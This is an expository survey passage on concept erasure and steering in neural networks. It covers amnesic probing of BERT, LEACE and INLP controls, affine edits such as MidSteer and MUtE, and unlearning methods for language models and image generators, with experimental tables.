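### Readable and used

A probe cannot show whether a language model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a hidden vector has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. Setting x₁ to zero changes every output if the next layer computes 2x₁ + x₂, but changes nothing if it computes only x₂. In both cases, a probe on the unedited vector identifies part of speech with 100% accuracy.

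Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, cite evidence that this gap between reading and use is real. Hewitt and Liang had shown that probes can learn to predict linguistically meaningless labels, and Ravichander and colleagues had found that models encode properties their task does not require. Amnesic probing therefore adds an intervention:

1. Train a probe to check that a layer contains the concept.
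2. Erase the concept from that layer.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it performs.
4. Repeat with a control edit, and compare the two losses.

Erasing a concept tests whether the model needs that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, contrasts erasure with activation patching, which can test whether the information found by a probe is sufficient to produce a behaviour.

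### Six linguistic properties in BERT

BERT learned to predict masked words from their context. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase six properties, one at a time, from BERT's final hidden vectors. The properties were a word's grammatical relation (such as subject or object), its fine-grained part of speech, its coarse part of speech, the kind of name it belongs to (if any), whether it begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. BERT's unchanged output layer then predicted words from the edited vectors.

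The first control removes the same number of directions at random. The second, the selectivity control, appends a vector for the true label to each erased vector and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the original drop; otherwise, the eraser also removed something else.

In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any edit was 94%.

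| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, erasure | Word accuracy, true labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Kind of name | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
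| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32.2 points, and removing random directions lowered it by 4.5, so 27.7 points of the drop are specific to the erased directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, although erasing them caused the largest raw drop. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing any 738 ruins the predictions. Returning the labels also did not fully restore accuracy.

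Phrase boundaries show most clearly the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Probes found them easily, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with how much erasure hurt word prediction, though six properties are too few for a precise estimate.

Guessing a hidden word is closer to what BERT was trained to do, and its accuracy on that task was 57.0%. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered this to 33.3%, while removing random dimensions lowered it only to 54.6%. For grammatical relations, INLP removed all 768 dimensions, so accuracy was 4.7% after either erasure or random removal, and we can't tell from this test whether BERT uses those relations.

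The damage also varied greatly by type of word. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on hidden conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Elazar and colleagues infer that part of speech matters most for small, closed classes of words.

In those classes, the label also nearly identifies the word, so some of the loss may be a loss of word identity. The selectivity control cannot separate this from the loss of the label itself, because the label "determiner" narrows the answer to a few words. When the words were hidden, returning the coarse labels raised accuracy to 66.5%, compared with the original 57.0%, because the label is itself a clue to the word. Accuracy can therefore recover fully even if the erasure did other damage.

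### What later layers rebuild

The same test can erase information at an earlier layer. When the words were hidden, erasing coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes read it accurately only towards the end of the network. When the words were visible, erasing it mattered most in layer 11, where it lowered the model's accuracy by 41 points, although probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer.

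Elazar and colleagues trained new probes on the layers after the edit to see whether the concept came back. With visible words, erasing coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 5.7 to 12.7 points, compared with 16.6 to 46.4 points when it was erased from a higher layer.

For hidden words, by contrast, no probe on a later layer scored above 42.1% after erasure from layer 2. The lowest score was 32.7%, barely above the 31.8% from always guessing the most common tag.

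Later layers can recover an erased concept because INLP removes only linear information, and those layers can turn nonlinear traces of the concept into linear ones. Recovery is probably easier when the word is visible, since the layers may retain enough of its identity to recompute its part of speech. Erasing a concept in an early layer can therefore have little effect on the output even if the model depends on that concept.

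### Smaller edits, smaller effects

*LEACE* repeated the layer-by-layer test with visible words and 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect in layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, with only a mild effect before layer 8 and its largest effect in layer 11.

The paper concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Its random control removed 18 dimensions, which makes it a fair comparison for LEACE but far too small for INLP. Elazar and colleagues had compared INLP with a random removal of the same size and also found the peak in layer 11, which suggests that INLP's peak in layer 6 came from general damage. But erasure in layer 11 leaves BERT only one more layer to rebuild the concept, so the late peak may partly reflect where recovery is hardest rather than where BERT relies most on part of speech.

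Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original test on three of the six properties. BERT's input again included the words to be predicted, and its accuracy before any edits was 94.1%. Each table cell gives word accuracy after erasure, followed by accuracy after separately removing the same number of random directions.

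| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean Projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP failed the random control on two properties, including fine part of speech, on which it had passed in the original study. It removed 765 directions for that property, up from 585 in the original study, a difference that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. The two smaller erasers passed on all three properties. Returning the true labels after either of them brought accuracy above 96%, compared with 87.1% for grammatical relations after INLP.

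These results are stronger evidence that BERT uses part of speech, but they suggest it does so less than the original study estimated. Erasing the fine-grained tags lowered accuracy by 82 points in that study and by 23 points with LEACE. When the words were masked, LEACE lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 37.6%, while removing random directions left it at 56.6%.

Mean Projection and LEACE removed the same number of directions, but Mean Projection reduced accuracy more every time. Part of the measured effect must therefore come from how the edit is made.

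The random control also matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the edit. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that, with hidden words, randomly edited vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the originals, versus 0.86 to 0.93 after LEACE. Because the control changes the vectors less, it makes the concept look more important than a control of equal size would. The results come from a single run, though other runs gave similar figures.

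### Erasing a concept from every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept, one remedy is to erase it again each time. *LEACE* introduced this procedure as concept scrubbing:

1. Fit an eraser to the vectors entering the first layer.
2. Apply it, and run the layer on the edited vectors.
3. Fit a new eraser to the vectors this produces for the next layer.
4. Continue to the last layer.

Fitting every eraser to the original model and switching them all on together may fail, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Suppose the mean vectors for nouns and verbs at layer 2 of the original model differ by (3, 1). An orthogonal eraser fitted there removes that direction. Editing layer 1 as well might change the difference at layer 2 to (0, 1). The old eraser would turn this into (−0.3, 0.9), which a linear probe can still use. An eraser fitted to the new vectors would remove the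 difference.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) that a program had tagged, and tested them on about as many more. They compared LEACE with SAL, an orthogonal projection. They could not use INLP, because applying it to several layers at once turns the output into gibberish.

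The measure is bits per byte, the average prediction loss per byte of text, so lower is better. The last row is a predictor that uses how common each token is but ignores context.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
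| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The random edit, which had the same rank as the concept erasure, barely affected any of these models. *LEACE* takes the contrast as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

The size of that reliance is much less certain. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE adds 1.04 bits to the loss, and SAL, which also guards the concept, adds 1.51 bits more than LEACE does. *LEACE* acknowledges that using SAL alone would have led to an overestimate. LEACE may also do extra damage, since Pythia 12B scrubbed with it predicts text worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information should not make context worse than useless, so some of this loss probably comes from the frozen network failing on inputs it cannot handle.

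### Why an effect can be too large

An eraser also removes correlated features, which the model may use for other reasons. Kumar and colleagues found that INLP ruined classifiers that had never learned the erased concept, and they explicitly raise this objection to amnesic probing. The objection also applies to LEACE.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that such critiques concern whether someone could retrain a model to use the concept, while amnesic probing tests what an existing model already does. This answers only part of the objection, since Kumar and colleagues' proof also covers a classifier that is not retrained.

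Canby and colleagues' experiment is a better answer because it measures the damage directly. BERT had to choose between forms such as "lock" and "locks" in "the boy with the keys ... the door". The edit targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and separate probes checked whether the number of "keys" was still readable. The researchers trained these probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated, so that neither could be predicted from the other.

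On a scale from 0 to 1, INLP scored 0.78 for leaving the second noun alone but only 0.33 for removing the subject's number. R-LACE scored 0.78 and 0.30. A perfect removal score required a probe trained on unedited vectors to give singular and plural equal probabilities. Such a probe may respond unpredictably to edited vectors, so the low scores do not show leakage in the usual sense. Canby and colleagues suspect the deeper problem is that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. They get better removal scores from edits that swap singular for plural.

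Erasure can produce representations that never occur with ordinary text. For example, if nouns lie at +1 and verbs at −1 along one direction, an eraser may move every word to 0, where no natural word lies. A drop in performance shows that later layers respond to this change, but their response may be unlike anything they do with ordinary text.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. They call the shift harmless for claims about behaviour when it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious when it activates pathways that are normally inactive.

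Measuring distance from natural activations does not tell these cases apart. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, then made edits meant to switch the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". On the pronoun task, distance was worse than chance at identifying the edits that succeeded through a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46).

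A better check reran the model with later neurons kept within their normal ranges for the same answer. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen tested edits that insert information, so the rate for erasers could differ, but the same check could be run after an erasure.

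### Why an effect can be too small

A model may store several copies of a concept, so an incomplete edit can leave a usable copy behind. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, criticises the common shortcut of removing only the direction found by a single probe. If a vector stores the same label twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy, the edit leaves (0, y) and a new probe can still recover the label perfectly. The model's performance after the edit then depends on which copy its later layers use, so neither a large drop nor the absence of one shows whether the model needed the label.

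Jiang trained small networks, and fine-tuned pretrained ones, on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. After the shortcut, new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In Mamba, a language model that uses a running state instead of attention, the edit lowered performance on that task by only 0.02%.

Jiang then used INLP to remove directions until linear probes failed. The two pretrained models, Pythia and Mamba, lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Retraining a probe after the edit is therefore a necessary check, and it takes little compute, though a linear probe detects only linearly encoded copies of the information.

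Nonlinear copies often survive even LEACE, as Avitan and colleagues found, and a model's own nonlinear layers may read them.

This complicates the results of Kumon and Yanaka's *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025). They trained a small network to translate English into Japanese, then tested it on familiar phrases in new grammatical positions. They found a subnetwork that translated 91.4% of one kind of test sentence correctly, compared with 47.0% for the whole network.

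Scrubbing phrase structure reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero, but scrubbing grammatical relations did not. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork relies on syntax and also on a solution that does not use syntax. The evidence for the non-syntactic solution is weaker, because the accuracy that remains after LEACE may come from syntax stored nonlinearly.

Recovery can also happen quickly. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase the spatial extent of astronomical objects after a model's first block. The variance in that quantity that a linear probe could explain fell from 90% to zero, but one attention step later the quantity was nearly as readable as before. Erasure still had an effect, though recovery weakened it. At the end of the encoder, a probe's score for redshift, another property of the objects, fell by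 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control.

### Controls in recent experiments

Most recent uses of the test involve small models. *LIBERTy* (2026) used LEACE to estimate how much individual symptoms influence disease predictions by fine-tuned models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper left out concepts such as gender and occupation because they have no natural "absent" value. LEACE can erase these concepts anyway, but it is then harder to say what situation the edited model represents.

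Newer controls match the size of the edit as well as the number of directions. Jiang compared removing each probe direction with removing random directions along which the vectors varied about as much. Removing the random directions barely changed performance. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) made a similar comparison while erasing three concepts from each layer of BERT. It also tested whether each erasure affected the tasks it should, and eight of 11 checks passed. Erasing negation from layer 6 lowered accuracy on one reasoning task from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it from some other layers raised it.

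*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) sets conditions for saying that a model of brain recordings uses a feature. The feature must be readable, and erasing it must reduce performance by an amount that is reliably above zero, survives a correction for multiple tests and exceeds the loss from erasing a random subspace. The study also fits erasers to shuffled labels and random targets to measure how much damage the fitting procedure does when there is no real concept to erase.

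## Affine edits that replace a concept

People who run language models often want to set a concept to a particular value, not just erase it. Steering does this by editing a model's internal vectors. Steering edits can be computed from the same class means and covariances as linear erasers.

Deleting a concept can be the wrong tool. For example, *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) points out that once a model can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text, it may write more toxic text.

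### From a shift to a matched distribution

The simplest edit adds the difference between the class means, δ, to every vector. In the two-dimensional example from the LEACE section, the women's mean is (0.5, 0) and the men's is (−0.5, 0), so δ is (1, 0). Adding δ to everyone moves the men's mean to (0.5, 0) and the women's to (1.5, 0). A frozen later layer would treat everyone as more female, but the groups are as far apart as before, so a new probe could separate them just as well. EleutherAI has shown that among edits that add a vector to change a binary concept, δ is the best direction in the worst case.

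Mean matching adds δ only to the men's vectors. Both groups then have the women's mean, (0.5, 0), so gender is linearly guarded, and a later layer receives vectors with that mean. Singh and colleagues prove that this is the smallest affine edit of one class that makes the means equal. In the example, it moves half the people by one unit, so the mean squared change is 0.5. Oracle LEACE moves each group halfway toward the other, so its mean squared change is only 0.25.

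The groups may still differ in spread. For a single number, covariance matching also rescales each man's distance from the men's mean by the ratio of the standard deviations:

x ↦ μ_w + (σ_w / σ_m)(x − μ_m).

Suppose the men have mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the women have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2. A man at 0.5 moves to 1.5 under mean matching and to 2.5 under covariance matching. For vectors, the ratio becomes a matrix computed from the covariance matrices of the source class (Σ_s) and the target class (Σ_t):

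A = Σ_s^{−1/2} (Σ_s^{1/2} Σ_t Σ_s^{1/2})^{1/2} Σ_s^{−1/2}.

This formula comes from optimal transport, which studies how to turn one distribution into another while moving its points as little as possible. If both classes are Gaussian, the map turns the source distribution into the target distribution with the least mean squared movement. For other distributions, Singh and colleagues prove that it is the smallest affine edit of the source class that matches both means and covariances, if the covariance matrices have full rank. The classes can then still differ in ways that means and covariances don't capture, and a nonlinear attacker could use those differences.

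Covariance matching also addresses the neighbour test that Gonen and Goldberg applied to word vectors. Once the means and covariances match, the average squared distance between two people's vectors is twice the total variance, whether or not they share a gender. This holds only on average, so a small neighbourhood could still consist mostly of one gender.

Both kinds of matching require knowing each vector's class. Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy, and edited only the vectors it classified as male.

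### The experiments of 2024

Singh and colleagues moved male biographies from *Bias in Bios* towards female ones, then trained a new linear classifier to predict profession. Each cell gives the RMS gap in true positive rates, followed by accuracy.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 / 79.9% | 0.168 / 67.6% | 0.143 / 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 79.7% | 0.093 / 67.0% | 0.133 / 79.5% |
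| Mean matching | 0.141 / 79.7% | 0.094 / 67.0% | 0.139 / 79.7% |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.093 / 78.5% | 0.070 / 66.0% | 0.085 / 78.3% |

Mean matching and LEACE gave similar results, as expected, since both equalise the means and the classifier was retrained. Matching the covariances reduced the gap further in all three models. After this, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender, roughly the level expected by chance.

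A second experiment moved the representations of tweets in Standard American English towards those of tweets in African-American English. The gap between dialects no longer grew with the imbalance in the training data, and matching the covariances added little. With balanced data, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the positive tweets were in African-American English, accuracy after the edit was 63.5%.

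The toxicity experiment used GPT-2 Large, which was already an old model. Singh and colleagues fitted the maps to comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. During generation, they edited the last hidden vector whenever it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. The model wrote 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and Perspective API, an automated service, rated them for toxicity.

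| Method | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Share rated toxic | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 2% | 27.2 |

DExperts, the strongest competitor, reduced toxicity more than the affine edits did and kept the text more fluent. The affine edits were appealing because they needed no further training of the language model and no gradients during generation.

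### Reversing the covariance

*MidSteer* derives the formal link between steering and erasure. To delete a concept, steering usually scales δ to a unit vector s and replaces x with x − (x·s)s. This edit is identical to LEACE on centred and whitened data. But a model's actual vectors are rarely whitened, and plain deletion then usually changes them more than LEACE does.

Subtracting twice as much, x − 2(x·s)s, reflects each vector to the opposite side. The version that accounts for correlations in the data, LEACE-Switch, is the smallest affine edit that reverses the cross-covariance:

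Cov(r(X), Z) = −Cov(X, Z).

LEACE-Switch moves every vector in the same direction as LEACE but twice as far. In the running example, where the covariance matrix is [[4, 2], [2, 2]], LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), and LEACE-Switch sends it to (2x₂ − x₁, x₂). The point (3, 1) goes to (1, 1) under LEACE and to (−1, 1) under LEACE-Switch.

| Edit | New vector | Covariance of first coordinate with gender | Mean squared change |
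|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE-Switch | (2x₂ − x₁, x₂) | −0.25 | 8 |
| Plain deletion | (0, x₂) | 0 | 4 |
| Plain reflection | (−x₁, x₂) | −0.25 | 16 |

The change is four times as large for switching as for deletion because every point moves twice as far. LEACE-Switch also keeps the vectors' covariance matrix at [[4, 2], [2, 2]], whereas the plain reflection turns the covariance between the two coordinates from 2 into −2. After the reflection, a later layer would receive combinations of values that were rare in the original data.

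### Horses into motorcycles

Reversal works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. Reversal also assumes that every input belongs to one of the two concepts, which is reasonable for a binary label but not for horses and motorcycles.

The method called MidSteer instead makes the edited vectors covary with the source concept as the original vectors covaried with the target. Let c₁ and c₂ be the cross-covariances of the source and target concepts. For centred data with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the edit is

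x ↦ x + (c₂ − c₁) × (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁).

The fraction measures how strongly the source concept is present, and the edit moves the vector from source towards target by that amount. Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE, and setting it to −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch. The edit maps c₁ to c₂, but it leaves c₂ in place only if c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₂ is zero, so it is safest when the two concepts are orthogonal after whitening.

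The researchers tested the methods on SDXL, a text-to-image model. The scores measure how well the images match the words "horse" and "motorcycle".

| Method | Horse prompts, horse score | Horse prompts, motorcycle score | Motorcycle prompts, motorcycle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.0 | 49.1 | 70.7 |
| Plain reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

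All three edits replaced the horses, but only MidSteer kept the motorcycles. Because each edit is a single affine map, a developer can fold it into the model's weights, and generation takes no longer than before. A developer can't do this with mean matching, because it has to classify each vector first.

The theory was less accurate for language models. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 10 how much Llama 2 7B's answers were about each concept. Using MidSteer to replace horses with motorcycles at strength 1, where the formula applies exactly, lowered the horse score only from 9.8 to 9.7. At strength 3, which triples the movement, the horse score was 0.1 and the motorcycle score was 9.5, with little effect on other animals. Stronger edits also affected related concepts. For example, replacing chihuahuas with muffins at strength 5 lowered the dog score on questions about dogs from 9.7 to 3.7.

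MidSteer's safety results were mixed. On toxic prompts, it lowered Llama 2's toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281 at strength 5 without reducing the model's helpfulness score. In Qwen 2.5 14B, toxicity rose from 0.265 to about 0.28 at strengths 1 to 3, then fell slightly below 0.265 at higher strengths. Switching violence to peace in SDXL at strength 5 also made pictures for prompts about anger more peaceful. The comparisons included plain steering and LEACE-Switch but not the matching methods of Singh and colleagues.

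### An eraser that can be run backwards

*MUtE* connects erasure and replacement without restricting either to a single affine map. Since an ideal eraser removes only the concept, it consists of one invertible map per class (f₁, f₂ and so on), each taking its class to the same distribution. To move a vector x from class 1 to class 2, one erases it with f₁ and then applies the inverse of f₂, which gives f₂⁻¹(f₁(x)). The result is called a counterfactual representation.

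If the vectors were single numbers, each map could replace a value with its percentile within the person's gender. A woman at the 80th percentile among women would then become a man at the 80th percentile among men. But reversing the men's percentiles would erase gender just as well, and it would pair the highest-scoring women with the lowest-scoring men, so perfect erasure alone does not determine the right counterfactual. *MUtE* therefore assumes that changing the concept is mostly a fixed shift, as it often is in language models.

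The method rotates the vectors, replaces each coordinate with the normal-distribution value for its percentile within the class, and repeats both steps. The first round aligns the class medians, which favours a shift. The method needs a predicted class for each new vector, and it tends to move misclassified vectors in the wrong direction.

When used as an eraser on BERT's biography vectors, MUtE lowered profession accuracy from 80.0% to 70.2% and the RMS gap from 0.164 to 0.091. Two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, reached smaller gaps but lowered accuracy to 55.4% and 51.2%. On the tweets, both had higher accuracy and smaller gaps than MUtE.

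The paper tested replacement by editing the vectors of 628 short biographies to change their gender, then using another model to turn the vectors back into text. The table gives the share of gendered words, such as "he" and "her", that matched the new gender. BLEU measures how much the wording overlaps with a correct version, made by swapping the gendered words in the original text.

| Source of the vector | Gendered words that match | BLEU |
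|---|---|---|
| Correct text, converted to a vector and back | 98% | 78.7 |
| Mean matching | 46% | 61.0 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Affine approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

*MUtE* attributes the high BLEU scores of the two matching methods to their changing too little. This is plausible, but MUtE's low score is still a shortcoming, because the first row shows that a vector can change gender fully and keep most of the wording. In one example, MUtE correctly changed "he" to "she" but also changed the location of the person's college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and invented a university. The affine approximation changed gender even more often, so the matching methods' weaker results do not show that affine maps are too simple for the task.

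### Two standards of success

Deletion succeeds when a newly trained attacker fails. Replacement succeeds when the existing model's output changes as intended and everything else stays the same.

Canby and colleagues scored both replacement and removal with their probes, which were trained on unedited vectors. In every layer of BERT, all the replacement methods scored higher than INLP and R-LACE, and the edits with the best scores changed the model's verb choices the most. These probes are a reasonable test of replacement because the later layers also learned from unedited vectors, but they are a poor test of privacy because a real attacker can train on edited ones.

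An edit can replace a concept perfectly without hiding it. Applying LEACE-Switch twice restores the original vectors, so the edit removes no information, and a new linear probe with reversed weights can recover gender as accurately as before. Decisions can also become fairer without hiding the concept. In an experiment in *MUtE*, classifiers were trained on 50,000 biographies together with a counterfactual copy of each. Their RMS gap fell from 0.171 to about 0.10, although the vectors they received at test time were unedited and still contained gender.

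Successful deletion also does not guarantee a change in output. *MidSteer* tested deletion by applying LEACE to the attention outputs of Llama 2 7B. At strength 1, which removes all covariance with the concept, the horse score on questions about horses fell only from 8.6 to 8.5, probably because the word "horse" still reached later layers by routes that the edit did not affect. At strength 3, the score dropped to 0.2, but scores for unrelated subjects such as legislators also fell by almost half. Strength 3 reverses the covariance and doubles its size instead of removing it, so a linear probe on the edited vectors could easily detect the concept.

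An edit can meet both standards if it gives the vectors from every class the same distribution as the target class. An attacker then can't tell which class an input came from, and the later layers treat every input as a member of the target class. Covariance matching achieves this for Gaussian classes when it uses the true labels. The autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* is designed to do it more generally by decoding every erased vector with the same concept value. Someone still has to check that the rest of the content survives, as the example of the invented university shows. Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit has passed only the behavioural test.

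## Erasing an attribute compared with unlearning knowledge

"Concept erasure" also refers to a different task, changing a model so that it no longer produces certain content. A developer might want a language model to stop answering questions about Harry Potter, or an image generator to stop drawing dogs or imitating Van Gogh. For language models, this task overlaps with machine unlearning. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the two kinds of concept erasure have different criteria for success.

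| | Erasing an attribute | Unlearning knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What the method removes | A property of each input, such as the gender of the person in a biography | Facts or skills, such as the plot of a novel or the ability to draw a dog |
| What it edits | Vectors | Usually the model's weights |
| What defines the target | A label for each input | A set of texts, or the concept's name |
| How researchers test it | They train new attackers on the edited vectors | They question the model, then retrain it on related material and question it again |

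Triantafillou and colleagues define success at unlearning by comparison with a model that never trained on any example of the concept. They distinguish unlearning from "untraining", which removes only the influence of particular examples, such as one user's data. Untraining a single summary of Harry Potter might change nothing, because the model would have learned the plot from other texts.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

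A model can represent an attribute without having the knowledge that goes with it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text with the medical content filtered out. The largest models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Yet linear probes on the filtered models' hidden vectors distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as probes on a model trained on the unfiltered text.

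Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models separate tokens they have trained on from tokens they have not. The probes did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation.

Erasing an attribute can leave related knowledge in the model. Suppose an eraser gives medical and non-medical sentences the same mean vector at one layer. The label "medical" is then linearly guarded at that layer, but the vectors may still distinguish insulin from aspirin, and the later layers still have the weights that connect insulin with diabetes.

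### Erased pictures that come back

Erasing a concept from an image generator can involve almost the same mathematics as erasing an attribute. A generator such as Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into vectors, and weight matrices pass information from these vectors to the picture. UCE replaces a matrix W₀ with a matrix W chosen so that the target concept's vector c has nearly the same effect as the vector c* of a harmless substitute, while the effects of a list of other concepts change as little as possible.

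UCE minimises the total squared error, so it can also distort the concepts it is supposed to preserve. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, instead require the effect of every preserved vector to stay exactly the same. They can also choose c* by projecting c onto the space spanned by a set of safe concepts. If the safe and preserved concepts are the same and u = c − c* is not zero, their solution simplifies to

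W = W₀(I − uuᵀ / uᵀu).

The part in brackets is the orthogonal projection that INLP and Mean Projection use, except that u comes from one concept's vector rather than from a classifier or a difference between groups.

The guarantee covers only the vectors used to compute the edit. Suppose the preserved concept is at (1, 0, 0), the word "dog" is at (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a description of a dog that avoids the word is at (0.8, 0, 0.6). The edit removes the second coordinate, so "dog" now acts like (0.8, 0, 0). The description's second coordinate is already 0, so the edit doesn't affect it, and the generator will draw the same picture from it as before.

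*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested whether erased concepts return in this way. It applied five earlier methods to 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles and logos. It then prompted the edited generators with each concept's name and with descriptions that left the name out, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", and used image classifiers to check what appeared in the pictures. The table gives the results for objects.

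| Generator | Target absent, prompted by name | Target absent, long description | Unrelated objects drawn correctly | Similar objects drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.7% | 23.2% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| ESD | 89.7% | 61.7% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 82.6% | 73.8% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 98.6% | 70.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

MACE seemed to erase an object almost perfectly when the prompt named it, but the object still appeared in 29.5% of pictures generated from long descriptions. UCE did worse on names and better on descriptions, so the choice of test changes the ranking, as the choice of attacker does for erased vectors. Erasure also did more damage to concepts closely related to the target. For example, the edited generators had trouble drawing motorbikes after bicycles were erased. A test that used only unrelated objects would have missed most of this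 damage.

The scores should be compared with those of the unedited generator. After erasure, descriptions of celebrities rarely produced the right person, but the unedited generator also failed 92.5% of the time when given long descriptions.

Wei and colleagues also measured whether pictures of "a person" looked more like pictures of men than of women, and more like pictures of White people than of Black or Asian people. They report that ESD amplified both gender and ethnic bias, but in their main table its gender score rose in every domain while its ethnicity scores stayed the same or fell.

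### Removing knowledge from token embeddings

A language model first looks up a fixed vector, or embedding, for each token. Most methods for removing knowledge leave these embeddings alone and edit the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately and play a large part in recalling facts. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that the embeddings help a model relearn what it has lost. Their method, EMBER, edits them in three steps:

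1. Collect 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. Approximate the embedding of every token in them as a weighted sum of shared directions, called features, with each feature contributing to only 1% of the tokens.
2. Keep the features whose average weight is more than twice as large on tokens found only in the concept's sentences as on tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then checks that each feature's tokens fit the concept.
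3. Subtract those features from the embeddings of the concept's tokens.

If the embedding of "Harry" were 0.9 times a feature for first names plus 0.4 times a feature for wizards, EMBER would subtract the wizard part and keep the rest. In practice, Suslik and colleagues often subtract more than the estimated amount because this improves erasure.

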